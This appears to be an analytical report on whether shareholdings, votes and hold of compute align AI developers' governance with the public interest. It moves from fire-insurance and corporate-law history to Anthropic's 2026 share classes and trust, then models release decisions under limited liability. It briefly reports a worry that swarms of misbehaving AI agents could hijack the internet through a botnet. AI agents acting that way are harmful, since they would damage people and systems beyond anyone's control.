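# Whether financial or compute stakes align AI developer governance with the public interest

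## The idea that an owner takes better care

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and most of the people with power over those companies also have a financial interest in them. Founders and employees hold shares or options, outside investors hold more, and a firm that supplies chips or data centres may also be a shareholder. Each of these is a stake, meaning anything a person or body stands to gain or lose through a developer. The public interest is the sum of gains and losses to everyone affected, including owners. Whether stakes lead their holders to govern a developer in the public interest matters to an official reviewing a restructuring, and equally to a legislator, director or investor deciding how far to trust the arrangement.

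The argument that a stake in something encourages care is much older than AI. Someone who owns and possesses a thing, the argument goes, will guard it better than anyone else, because nobody else loses as much when it is gone. Fire insurers relied on a version of this argument for more than a century, and when their disputes with policyholders went to court, judges had to explain the reasoning.

### Fire insurance and the sole owner

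In April 1823 two Virginians, Joseph Lawrence and Thomas Poindexter, insured a stone mill near Fredericksburg for $7,000, describing it as their own. The mill burned down the following February. It then emerged that they held half of it partly on a lease and partly as mortgagees (lenders with the property as security), and the other half under a purchase contract whose terms they had not met. The insurer refused to pay, and its secretary told their agent, among other things, that Poindexter had started the fire.

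In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Columbian Insurance Co. of Alexandria v. Lawrence* (1829), Chief Justice John Marshall explained why title matters to an insurer. An insurer, he wrote, sells a policy in the confidence that the customer will take the precautions his own interest suggests. Insurers "do not rely so much upon the principles as on the interest" of the person insured, so they need to know how large that interest is. The court found that the two men had enough of an interest to insure but had misdescribed it, and sent the case back for a new trial.

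Marshall wanted customers to disclose their interest, but insurers went further and made full ownership a condition of the policy. In *World Fire Marine Ins. Co. v. Bugarosky* (1935), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma considered a clause that voided a policy if "the interest of the insured be other than unconditional and sole ownership". Ownership is sole when nobody else owns a part, and unconditional when no outstanding condition limits it. The court justified the clause by citing a legal encyclopaedia, which said that people with little or uncertain interest in a building may be careless with it, or worse.

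The clause could be harsh. Bugarosky had paid half the price of her house and inherited a third of her first husband's half, so she owned two-thirds of it and had a right to live there. After the fire, the court allowed her $112.50 for her furniture and a premium refund of $43.82. She would get nothing for the house unless she could prove fraud, or show that the insurer had known the state of her title or waived the clause.

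Other judges gave more weight to who bore the loss than to proof of title. The Caldwell brothers, merchants in Scottsboro, Alabama, had a storehouse on a lot that one of them had traded a horse for, and he could not say whether anyone had ever written a deed. Their insurer argued that without proof of title they could recover nothing. In *Capital City Insurance v. Caldwell Bros* (1892), Chief Justice Stone upheld their claim. He reasoned that an absolute owner watches over property more closely than a tenant or part-owner does, and that this watchfulness grows with the size of the share. The form of the title made no difference, he wrote, because "the interest, not the evidence of it, is the stimulus."

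Stone based this on common experience and cited no loss records. Insurers did not trust an owner's financial interest alone. In *Queen of Arkansas Insurance v. Pendola* (1910), the Arkansas Supreme Court quoted the view that a new partner in a business may be a danger, and that a departing partner may take away the integrity and skilful care the insurer had counted on. On that view, an insurer relies on particular people, and a sale can undo the bargain even when the buyer has just as much to lose.

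### Insurable interest and moral hazard

The ownership clause rests on a more general rule that nobody may insure a thing without an insurable interest in it. The Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law* (2015), a review of the British rules, traces the first statute to 1745. Parliament had found that people were insuring ships in which they had no interest, and that many ships were then fraudulently lost. An Act of 1774 extended the ban to life insurance, after gamblers had taken out policies on George II and Sir Robert Walpole and newspapers had printed the odds of survival.

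Judges have never quite agreed on what counts as an insurable interest. In *Lucena v Craufurd* (1806), Mr Justice Lawrence said a person is interested in a thing if he has "benefit from its existence, prejudice from its destruction". Lord Eldon required a legal right in the property or under a contract about it. The difference matters for companies. In a 1925 case, a company's sole shareholder had insured its timber in his own name. After a fire, the House of Lords rejected his claim because the timber belonged to the company and he had no legal right in it. A haulage firm, however, may insure its customers' goods for their full value simply because it has charge of them.

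The everyday word "owner" blurs the differences between cash-flow rights, control rights and possession, which matter in these cases. A cash-flow right, which the timber shareholder had, is a claim on a company's profits or sale value. A control right is a power to decide or block, such as a vote, a board seat or a veto. Possession is physical or technical hold of a thing, such as the haulage firm's hold of the goods. In AI, it means hold of the chips, the data centres and the model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model).

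The modern reason for requiring an insurable interest is moral hazard, which means being careless because someone else will bear the loss. Lawyers also use the term for arson and murder. *Insurance Law's Hapless Busybody* (Loshin, 2007) quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1911 that a policy on the life of someone in whom the holder has no interest gives the holder a "sinister counter interest" in that person's death.

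Loshin nevertheless thinks that the insurable interest requirement makes matters worse. A policy that pays $100 on an event with a 20 per cent chance costs the insurer $20 on average. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that a court would void the policy because the buyer lacks an interest, the expected cost drops to $10, and the insurer has a reason to sell more of the doubtful policies the rule is meant to stop. It can keep the premium if the event doesn't happen and use the missing interest to contest the claim if it does. Legal interest is also only a rough guide to how much someone cares about a property. A merchant with no legal interest in a farmer's field may care about it because the farmer is his best friend, while an owner may be glad to lose a building. Loshin would drop the rule and let insurers bear the cost of the risks they accept, since they can screen customers better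 than judges can.

Defenders of the rule include the economic analysts Samuel Rea and George Swan. Loshin raises one possible defence in order to answer it, which is that any workable test will catch some harmless contracts and this one is still the most efficient available. Another defence is that if insurers expect to avoid paying some claims, competition should force them to lower premiums. Loshin replies that customers cannot spot the flaw in what they buy, and that even under perfect competition the rule would at best do nothing.

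British judges have reduced some of the problem by tending to find an interest once the insurer has taken the premium. The 50 per cent in Loshin's example is an assumption, and the perverse incentive shrinks quickly as that figure falls. At 5 per cent the insurer still expects to pay $19. The Law Commission proposed to keep the requirement. Loshin's other complaint, about using interest as a guide to care, is harder to answer. A legal interest is evidence, sometimes weak, that someone will be careful, and a party who profits from the appearance of an interest has little reason to check whether it is real. The same caution applies to a founder's shareholding when a company offers it as proof of prudence.

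### Property and the vote

Englishmen once used the same reasoning to decide who could vote. In October 1647, after the king's defeat in the civil war, the soldiers of the New Model Army met at Putney to work out terms for a settlement. *The Lords and the Putney Debates* (History of Parliament, 2023) recounts how the Levellers, radical agitators with friends among the soldiers, surprised the army's leaders with a manifesto, the *Agreement of the People*. Its first article would have distributed seats in parliament by number of inhabitants, and some of its supporters wanted an equal vote for every inhabitant who had not lost his birthright.

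According to the *Extract from the debates at the General Council of the Army, Putney*, Commissary-General Henry Ireton objected that nobody had a right to help choose the lawmakers without a "permanent fixed interest in this kingdom". He used "permanent" to mean "not able to be removed anywhere else". Freehold land qualified, as did membership of a town corporation, because a man could not carry his right to trade there to another town. Money did not qualify, and neither did a tenancy at full rent, even one of twenty years. The size of the interest mattered little, since a man with forty shillings a year from his land had the same vote in the shire as one with ten thousand pounds. Ireton worried that a man who is "here today and gone tomorrow" has less reason to care about the peace of the country. Colonel Nathaniel Rich added that people without a permanent interest outnumbered the others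 five to one, and might lawfully vote to share out everybody's goods.

Colonel Thomas Rainsborough answered that the "poorest he that is in England has a life to live" as much as the greatest, and that no man owes strict obedience to a government he had no voice in choosing. He added that he had known landed gentlemen, the kind of men who sat in parliament, to turn their poor neighbours out of doors. Major William Rainsborough said that the main purpose of government is to preserve persons as well as estates, and that his person was dearer to him than his estate.

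Ireton makes a strong case that a fixed estate gives its owner a reason to look after it. But it gives him no reason to look after the tenant down the road, and may give him one to evict the tenant. Ireton was also right that an interest steadies its holder only for as long as he cannot take it elsewhere, which matters a good deal for companies. By his measure, a share that its owner can sell in a morning would hardly count.

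### Other people's money

In business, the worry was instead about people with power and too little to lose. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith wrote that nobody can expect the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, to watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners in a private firm. He expected negligence and waste. He also doubted that shareholders would be much of a check, since most of them understood little of the business and were content to take their dividend.

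Smith conceded that joint-stock directors had one advantage over those who ran the older regulated companies. Each member of a regulated company traded on his own account, so its directors had private business that could distract them from the common good of the trade. A joint-stock director had only his share of the common profits, so he was more likely to maintain the forts and garrisons that protected them.

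Michael Jensen and William Meckling turned Smith's remark into a model in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). A founder who owns all of a company and spends $100 of its money on a grander office than the work needs bears the full $100 cost. If the founder has first sold 60 per cent of the shares, the same office costs the founder $40 and the outside shareholders $60, so a founder who values the extra comfort at only $41 still gains by buying it. Investors expect this and pay less for the shares, which gives the founder a reason to accept audits and spending limits in advance. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of what the owners spend on watching the manager, what the manager spends on reassuring them, and the loss that remains after both.

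But in their model, shareholders of a heavily indebted company may favour very risky bets, because they keep the winnings while the lenders take much of the loss. Limited liability makes this possible by ensuring that shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel applied this reasoning to votes in *Voting in Corporate Law* (1983) and *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). Lenders, suppliers and employees have contracts that fix most of what the company owes them, while shareholders get whatever is left. Shareholders therefore gain or lose the most when a decision is slightly better or worse, and Easterbrook and Fischel conclude that shareholders should have the votes, in proportion to their shares.

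Easterbrook and Fischel accept that this fails near insolvency, when shareholders have little left to lose. The two mill-owners of 1823 may have been in that position. Their insurer offered evidence that they were insolvent, but Marshall's court still held that they had an interest in the mill. If their creditors would have taken everything, that legal interest may have given them little reason to sweep the chimney.

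These are theories of how investors can stop managers from wasting the investors' money. They give no reason to expect shareholders to protect strangers.

### When the argument works

Together, the insurance cases, the Putney debates and the theory of the firm suggest that a stake makes its holder take care under three conditions: the loss must fall on the holder, the holder must be able to prevent it, and the holder must not be able to pass it on or sell the stake first.

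Suppose an uninsured owner lives in a $300,000 house that stands alone in a field. Old wiring gives the house a 1 per cent chance of burning down this year, an expected loss of $3,000. An electrician offers to remove the danger for $2,000, and the owner accepts without any official having to ask. If the price were $5,000, the owner would decline, and rightly, because the work would cost more than it saved.

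If the same house stood in a street with nine others of equal value, and one fire would destroy them all, the expected loss to the street would be $30,000. The $5,000 rewiring would be well worth it for the street, but the owner's own expected loss would still be only $3,000, so the owner would still decline. The owner's stake is unchanged, and it motivates only as much care as one house warrants.

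Both kinds of fire appear in the old cases. Lawrence and Poindexter told their insurer that the mill stood on an island, with nothing but a corn house within thirty yards. Stone, writing about a merchant's storehouse, began by remarking that town buildings stand so close together that a fire in one endangers the rest. Insurers allowed for this danger in their premiums. They also split neighbouring risks among several companies so that one fire would not ruin any of them, but the ownership clause did nothing to protect the neighbours.

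Bugarosky's case shows how the other conditions can fail. She had two-thirds of a house to lose, but she could not check the stove because she had let most of the house to tenants and gone to Chicago, where her daughter was ill. Insurance also allows an owner to pass on a loss. Her policy limited cover to three-quarters of the property's value, which left her with a quarter of any loss. An uninsured owner who knows the wiring is bad can also avoid the loss by selling to an unaware buyer.

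Harm from an AI developer's work most often follows a release. Deployment risk is the chance that releasing or using a model causes harm. Some of that harm falls on the developer. If a model gives customers bad answers, some of them leave and the shareholders lose money. But if a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer an external harm, meaning one that falls on people who are neither owners nor customers of the developer. The shareholders then lose money only to the extent that courts or regulators make the developer pay or customers leave, and limited liability caps that loss.

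The house in the field has one owner, who lives there and decides about the wiring, but in an AI developer different parties can hold those roles. An investor may have a large claim on the profits but no vote and no access to the machines. A cloud company may hold the model weights on its servers without a seat on the board, and a trustee may have the power to appoint directors with no money in the company. To find out whether anyone has both the motive and the means to prevent a given harm, an official has to check the three conditions separately for each party.

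## Recording who owns, who votes and who holds the machines

An official who wants to check those conditions needs a record of what each party has. The simplest is a table with a row for each party and columns for cash-flow rights, control rights and possession of the machines. Every entry needs a date, because a funding round or stock-market listing can change several entries in a day.

Companies already keep a share register, which lists shareholders and how many shares each holds. If every share carries the same claim on profits and one vote, the register shows how both profits and votes are divided. It would badly mislead anyone studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One Anthropic share carries more than half the votes on most shareholder questions but no claim on profits, another carries the right to elect most of the board, and billions of ordinary-looking shares carry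 no vote. A register also leaves out the staff's unused options and the companies that own the machines.

Anthropic is a good developer to examine in full because it had to publish a prospectus before it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), divides the company's common stock into five classes. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of any director the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose.

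| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff, earlier investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
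| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

The seven members of the Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote.

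Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders if the founders cannot form a majority. Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without diluting the founders' 50.1 per cent of the general vote. The founders lose that share once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days. If only three were left, two of them could therefore still direct half the general vote.

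The founders also vote their own Class A shares. After the listing each has about 3.2 per cent of Class A, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts at 1.6 per cent of the total vote. Seven such holdings add about 11 percentage points, so the founders have about 61 per cent of the vote if they agree. Dario Amodei can also vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend the grants), even though the money from those shares has gone to charity.

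All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 per cent and still have a say over the Class F share. The pledge reduces the founders' cash-flow rights but doesn't affect their main control right. It probably also weakens their profit motive, though not completely, since someone who plans to fund a cause with shares still wants the shares to be worth more.

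According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and those votes end when the Class F share does.

### The trust and the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the opposite position to an ordinary investor, with a large control right and no cash-flow right. It has seats for five trustees, whom the prospectus describes as "financially disinterested", meaning that they have no financial stake in the company's success. Four of the seats have occupants:

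- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trustees can elect and remove the Class T directors, who fill a majority of the authorised board seats. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and have no authority over strategy or daily management. A record of formal rights cannot establish whether the trustees would use their power against the company's commercial interest, or how investors could take it from them.

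According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust's power and the founders' 50.1 per cent should not be added together or set against each other, because they apply to different votes. The trust chooses most directors. The Founder LLC normally decides who gets the other board seats and whether general shareholder resolutions pass. Public investors therefore choose no directors unless the founders fail to agree.

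A body entitled to appoint most of a board may not have appointed most of its sitting directors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had become a board majority, in a notice quoted by the business ethicist Kingston. By 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), four of the seven board seats belonged to the trust, but one of those four was empty. That left three trust-appointed directors out of six, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat. A careful record therefore names each sitting director and whoever has the right to appoint them.

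The directors' holdings also belong in the record, because the trustees have no stake but people they elect do. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, each have 9,410 restricted stock units, which become shares once certain conditions are met. Each man's units are worth about $780,000 at the offering price of $83. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, holds 176,050 shares, worth about $14.6 million at the same price.

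Before the listing, Liddell and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million more in shares, and a donor-advised fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in up to $300 million. Yasmin Razavi, who sat on the board for the preferred shareholders, owns no shares personally, but she is a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds do.

Committee seats can matter too. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from needing a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so any new majority of shareholders will take longer to replace directors.

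### What 10 per cent is a percentage of

The seven founders own about 10 per cent of Anthropic, according to a Reuters calculation in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They held about 1.67 billion shares between them after the offering, so the percentage depends on how many shares the whole company is taken to have. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) gives the pieces:

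| What goes into the total | Total shares | Founders' part |
|---|---|---|
| Shares outstanding after the offering | 13.20 billion | 12.7% |
| Plus 1.77 billion staff options and 1.07 billion unvested stock units | 16.04 billion | 10.4% |
| Plus 2.05 billion shares reserved for future grants | 18.09 billion | 9.3% |

The company's headline value also depends on which shares are counted. At $83 a share, it was worth $1.1 trillion on the narrowest count and $1.5 trillion on the widest, which includes shares that nobody has yet received. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gives a first-day closing value of $1.75 trillion, which fits the widest count at the closing price of $97.17.

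Reports can give different figures for the same founder's holding because they measure it against different totals. Before the listing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 per cent of the company. The prospectus gave it as 3.6 per cent of Class A shares alone. Both figures can be right, but a reader who compared them directly could wrongly conclude that he had nearly doubled his stake or sold almost half of it.

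Staff options are easy to miss because an option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and the share doesn't exist until the holder uses that right. The average fixed price at Anthropic is $2.91, so at a share price of $83 each option was worth about $80 on average, and all 1.77 billion were worth roughly $142 billion. The founders' 1.67 billion shares were worth about $139 billion, so a record without the options would leave out a group with as much at stake as the founders. The prospectus lists Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, with 9.5 million shares, but he holds only 153,960 of them outright and the rest are options.

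The opposite mistake is to count non-voting shares as influence. If a founder's 237 million shares are 3.2 per cent of Class A, there are roughly 7.4 billion Class A shares. That leaves more than 5.5 billion Class N shares, over two-fifths of Anthropic's outstanding equity, which carry no vote in general matters. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund has 846.8 million Class N shares, and Amazon and Google have large holdings. Class N shares generally become Class A when their holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer can gain votes that the seller did not have.

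Ownership percentages also go out of date. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Google held about 14 per cent of Anthropic, with a contractual cap, and estimated Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens. Anthropic then sold 956 million new shares in the offering. An investor who held 14 per cent just before that sale and bought nothing would have held about 13 per cent after it. Google bought more shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing, so its June figure needs checking against a later filing before anyone reuses it.

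### Who has the machines

Anthropic rents much of its compute, so the column for who holds the machines lists mostly other companies. They include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and, since May 2026, the AI business of SpaceX, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* and thezvi. Anthropic's total contractual obligations, most of them for computing, were $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus of 2 November.

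An official should split this column between the company that owns a data centre and the people who can copy, run or delete the model weights stored there, because a landlord may be able to cut the power but not read the files. Prospectuses name the landlords because the rent matters to investors, but they seldom explain who has the passwords and encryption keys, so the official will usually have to ask.

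### The other large developers

OpenAI is still private. It had been planning a listing, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled one out for 2026 as "ill-advised" at a time of high concern about AI safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). OpenAI last disclosed its full ownership split at its October 2025 recapitalization, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26 per cent, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors the remaining 47 per cent.

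The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. A count of today's shares would not include these. OpenAI has since raised more money, so the 2025 ownership percentages are probably too high for shareholders who did not invest in the new funding.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over his AI developer xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the listing concentrated power with Musk. Like Google, SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic while competing with it, so it needs its own record and a row in Anthropic's.

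At Alphabet, which owns Google, Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten and Class C shares have none. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of Class B. Mark Zuckerberg holds nearly all the ten-vote shares at Meta. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, and their AI laboratories have no separate shares. An Alphabet shareholder has a claim on search, YouTube and the rest of the group's business, so even a very large holding may be only a weak stake in how one AI model behaves.

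| Developer and date | Cash-flow rights | Control rights | Possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Founders 12.7% of outstanding shares; the rest with Amazon, Google, staff, funds and the public | Trust elects most directors; founders have about 61% of the general vote | Rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Foundation about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47% | Foundation appoints and removes all directors | Rents from Microsoft and other cloud companies |
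| SpaceX with xAI, June 2026 | Musk, earlier investors, staff and the public | Concentrated with Musk | Own data centres, partly rented out to Anthropic |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Page and Brin a little over a tenth | Page and Brin just over half the votes | Mostly its own data centres and chips |
| Meta, 2025 | Zuckerberg about 13% | Zuckerberg about 61% of the votes | Own and leased data centres |

### Influence without votes, and stakes about to be sold

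In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their formal right to dismiss Altman. Microsoft, the venture capital investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, campaigned against the decision. Altman was back within five days, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. None of the groups that campaigned for his return had the right to appoint a director, so a record made the week before would have correctly listed no control rights for them, even though they went on to prevail over the board.

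A fourth column for informal leverage is therefore worth adding, even though its entries are matters of judgement. It should list anyone whose departure the company could not easily survive. Amazon and Google have almost no votes at Anthropic, but 47 per cent of its 2025 revenue came through their cloud platforms, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian report based partly on Reuters. The chipmakers AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC joined Google and Microsoft in the $26 billion private sale. If all seven buyers paid the offering price, together they got only about 2.4 per cent of the outstanding shares. A supplier that can delay chip deliveries may have more influence than its small shareholding suggests.

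This kind of leverage can also be overstated. Anthropic is a very large customer, and a cloud company that cut it off would lose rental income and damage its own investment in Anthropic. The column should list what each party could do and what it would lose by doing it.

The record should also include the dates when insiders become free to sell their shares. After a listing, they usually agree not to sell during a lock-up period, commonly about six months. Until it ends, a fall in the share price hurts them and they can do little to avoid the loss. Afterwards, an employee who learns of a danger in a coming model can sell before anyone else finds out, subject to insider trading law.

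The seven founders were the only holders who sold shares in Anthropic's offering itself. Each sold about 3.4 million shares, or 1.4 per cent of their holding, for $280 million. Each founder therefore has an enormous sum that is no longer at risk, but the value of the other 98.6 per cent still depends on the company.

### How far votes have moved away from money

Dividing a controller's percentage of the votes by their percentage of the equity gives a rough measure of how far voting power is separated from ownership. The ratio is one in a company with a single class of ordinary shares. It is between four and five for Zuckerberg at Meta, and about the same for Page and Brin at Alphabet. The ratio for Anthropic's founders is similar, at just under five, although their structure looks unusual. They hold about 61 per cent of the general vote and 12.7 per cent of the outstanding shares.

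If the seven give away 80 per cent of their shares under the pledge, along with the votes that go with them, they will own about 2.5 per cent of the company and still have about 52 per cent of the general vote. Their share of the vote will then be around twenty times their share of the company.

Board elections differ more between the companies. Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect every director of Meta, and Page and Brin can do the same at Alphabet if they vote together. OpenAI's directors are all appointed by a non-profit that held about a quarter of the equity on the 2025 figures. Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the board but holds no equity, so it is the only one of these controllers to which the ratio cannot apply.

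This sort of separation has mostly not hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that US technology companies listing with more than one class of share since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The reason may be that founders with the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on keeping the votes. An official also can't learn from shareholder returns how a company treats people who own none of it.

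None of the four companies whose votes can be compared here follows Easterbrook and Fischel's rule that votes should be proportional to shares. The people who control these companies would bear only a small part of any fall in the company's value and collect only a small part of any rise. That gives them less reason to take risks for profit, and less reason to fear the losses if a risk turns out badly.

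## Working out how much of a harm falls on the owner

A small shareholding reduces an owner's reward and penalty in the same proportion, so its size does not affect whether the owner would gain overall from a decision such as releasing a new model. That depends on how much the whole company would gain and how much of any harm it would bear. An official can set out the decision with six quantities, shown here with figures for an invented case.

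| Symbol | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| G | The company's gain from releasing the model | $30 billion |
| B | The benefit to everyone else | Nothing |
| Δp | The chance of harm that the release adds | 1% |
| H | The harm to outsiders if it happens | $10,000 billion |
| λ | The share of that harm the company must pay for | 1 (all of it) |
| V | The value of the company | $1,500 billion |

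The owners gain on average from a release when

G > Δp × min(λH, V)

The term min(λH, V) is the company's bill for the harm or the company's value, whichever is smaller, because of limited liability. The public gains on average when

G + B > Δp × H

The public's sum includes G because the owners belong to the public too. It leaves out λ because compensation only moves a loss from the victims to the owners. If the company would win part of G from a rival, the rival's loss goes into B as a negative number.

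In the invented case, the owners have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,500 billion, an expected loss of $15 billion. They stand to gain $30 billion, so they release the model. The public's expected loss is 1 per cent of $10,000 billion, or $100 billion, so it would be $70 billion better off without the release. Even owners who protect their property perfectly would hold back only if they put the added risk above 2 per cent, while the public should want them to hold back at any risk above 0.3 per cent.

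The company in this case is worth about as much as Anthropic at its offering price, on the widest count of shares. A gain of $30 billion is large for one release, given that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to the journalist Moran. But the gain is only 2 per cent of the company's value, and a share price can move that much in a day.

The harm is harder to estimate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects that figure to rise as AI becomes more powerful. The example's $10,000 billion is well above his figure and a little under a tenth of the world's annual output.

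### Why a larger share makes no difference

A holder of 2 per cent of the hypothetical company would gain $600 million from the release and expect to lose $300 million. A holder of 50 per cent would gain $15 billion and expect to lose $7.5 billion. Both favour the release, because a larger share increases the gain and the expected loss in the same proportion.

Chief Justice Stone thought that owners with larger shares are more watchful, and he was right about the company's own money. Suppose a director could stop the company from wasting $40 million by doing $1 million worth of unpaid work. A director with a 2 per cent share would save $800,000 and would not do the work, while one with 50 per cent would save $20 million and would do it. The size of the share matters here because the director does all the work but gets only a share of the savings. In the release decision, the loss that the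 owners ignore falls on outsiders, whatever share of the company each owner holds.

It follows that the charitable pledge by Anthropic's founders would not change which releases pay them.

Fear of ruin can make an owner somewhat more cautious than this calculation implies. A founder with a whole fortune in one company may refuse a 1 per cent chance of losing it even when the average result is good. But once a harm is big enough to wipe out the shares, an owner who thinks only of money has no more reason to fear one ten times bigger. An index fund that owns shares in the companies a disaster would hurt also bears more of the harm, because part of H is then the fund's own loss.

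### When owners and the public agree

If the harm in the invented case were $1,000 billion instead of $10,000 billion, the company could pay for all of it. The owners and the public would each expect to lose $10 billion, and both would favour the release. If the added risk rose to 5 per cent, both would expect to lose $50 billion and would oppose the release. The calculation is the same for the owners and the public when the release has no outside benefits and the company can and must pay in full.

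The table keeps G at $30 billion and V at $1,500 billion and varies the rest.

| H | Δp | λ | B | Owners' expected loss | Public's expected loss | Owners | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000bn | 1% | 1 | 0 | $15bn | $100bn | Release | Hold back |
| $1,000bn | 1% | 1 | 0 | $10bn | $10bn | Release | Release |
| $1,000bn | 5% | 1 | 0 | $50bn | $50bn | Hold back | Hold back |
| $1,000bn | 5% | 0.1 | 0 | $5bn | $50bn | Release | Hold back |
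| $1,000bn | 5% | 1 | $100bn | $50bn | $50bn | Hold back | Release |

In the fourth row, the company pays for only a tenth of the harm, perhaps because victims cannot trace the harm to a model or because a court blames the criminal who used the model. The owners then release a model they would have held back if they had to pay for all the harm.

If customers leave or a government shuts the company down, the owners lose money even if no court awards damages. An official who expects that should replace λH with the likely fall in the company's value. If a small harm causes a large scandal, the owners may lose more than the victims.

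In the last row, the owners are too cautious. The model would bring other people $100 billion in benefits that the company cannot charge for, so its owners have no financial reason to count them. Such benefits could be very large. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and patients value a cure at far more than they pay for it.

The two errors can offset each other. Suppose the company collects half of a model's total benefit and pays for half of any harm. Its owners' gain and loss are both half the public's, so they make the right decision even though both figures are too low. For any harm the company can afford, the errors cancel out when λ equals G/(G + B). An official who raised λ to 1 without considering B could therefore stop releases that the public would want.

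### Shares as an option on the company

A harm that exceeds the company's value breaks this balance, because its shareholders don't have to cover the excess. They keep whatever the company is worth beyond what it owes, but if it owes more than it is worth, they lose only their shares. This makes a share much like an option, which its holder uses when it is profitable and otherwise lets lapse. Economists have analysed shares in this way since Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published their option-pricing method in 1973.

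If the owners in the invented case release the model, there is a 99 per cent chance that the company will be worth $1,530 billion and a 1 per cent chance that it will owe $10,000 billion and the shares will be worth nothing. On average the shares are worth $1,514.7 billion, slightly less than the simple formula implies because a disaster would also wipe out the $30 billion gain. If shareholders had to pay the whole bill themselves, the average would be $1,430 billion, and they would refuse to release the model. Not having to pay the rest of the bill is therefore worth $84.7 billion to them, which is also the expected damage for which nobody compensates the victims.

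Owners who can lose no more than their stake hold something like an option, which is worth more when the possible outcomes are further apart. Suppose their stake is $1,500 billion, and they are considering one model with a 10 per cent chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm and another with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10,000 billion. The expected harm is $100 billion in both cases, but the owners expect to lose $100 billion from the first and only $15 billion from the second. If releasing either model would earn them $30 billion, they would hold back the first and release the second. The owners' stake therefore gives the public far less protection against rare, enormous accidents than against more frequent, moderate ones.

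Jensen and Meckling saw this temptation in heavily indebted companies. But a lender can charge more interest or refuse to lend, while the people a model harms usually have no chance to bargain.

### The judgment-proof problem

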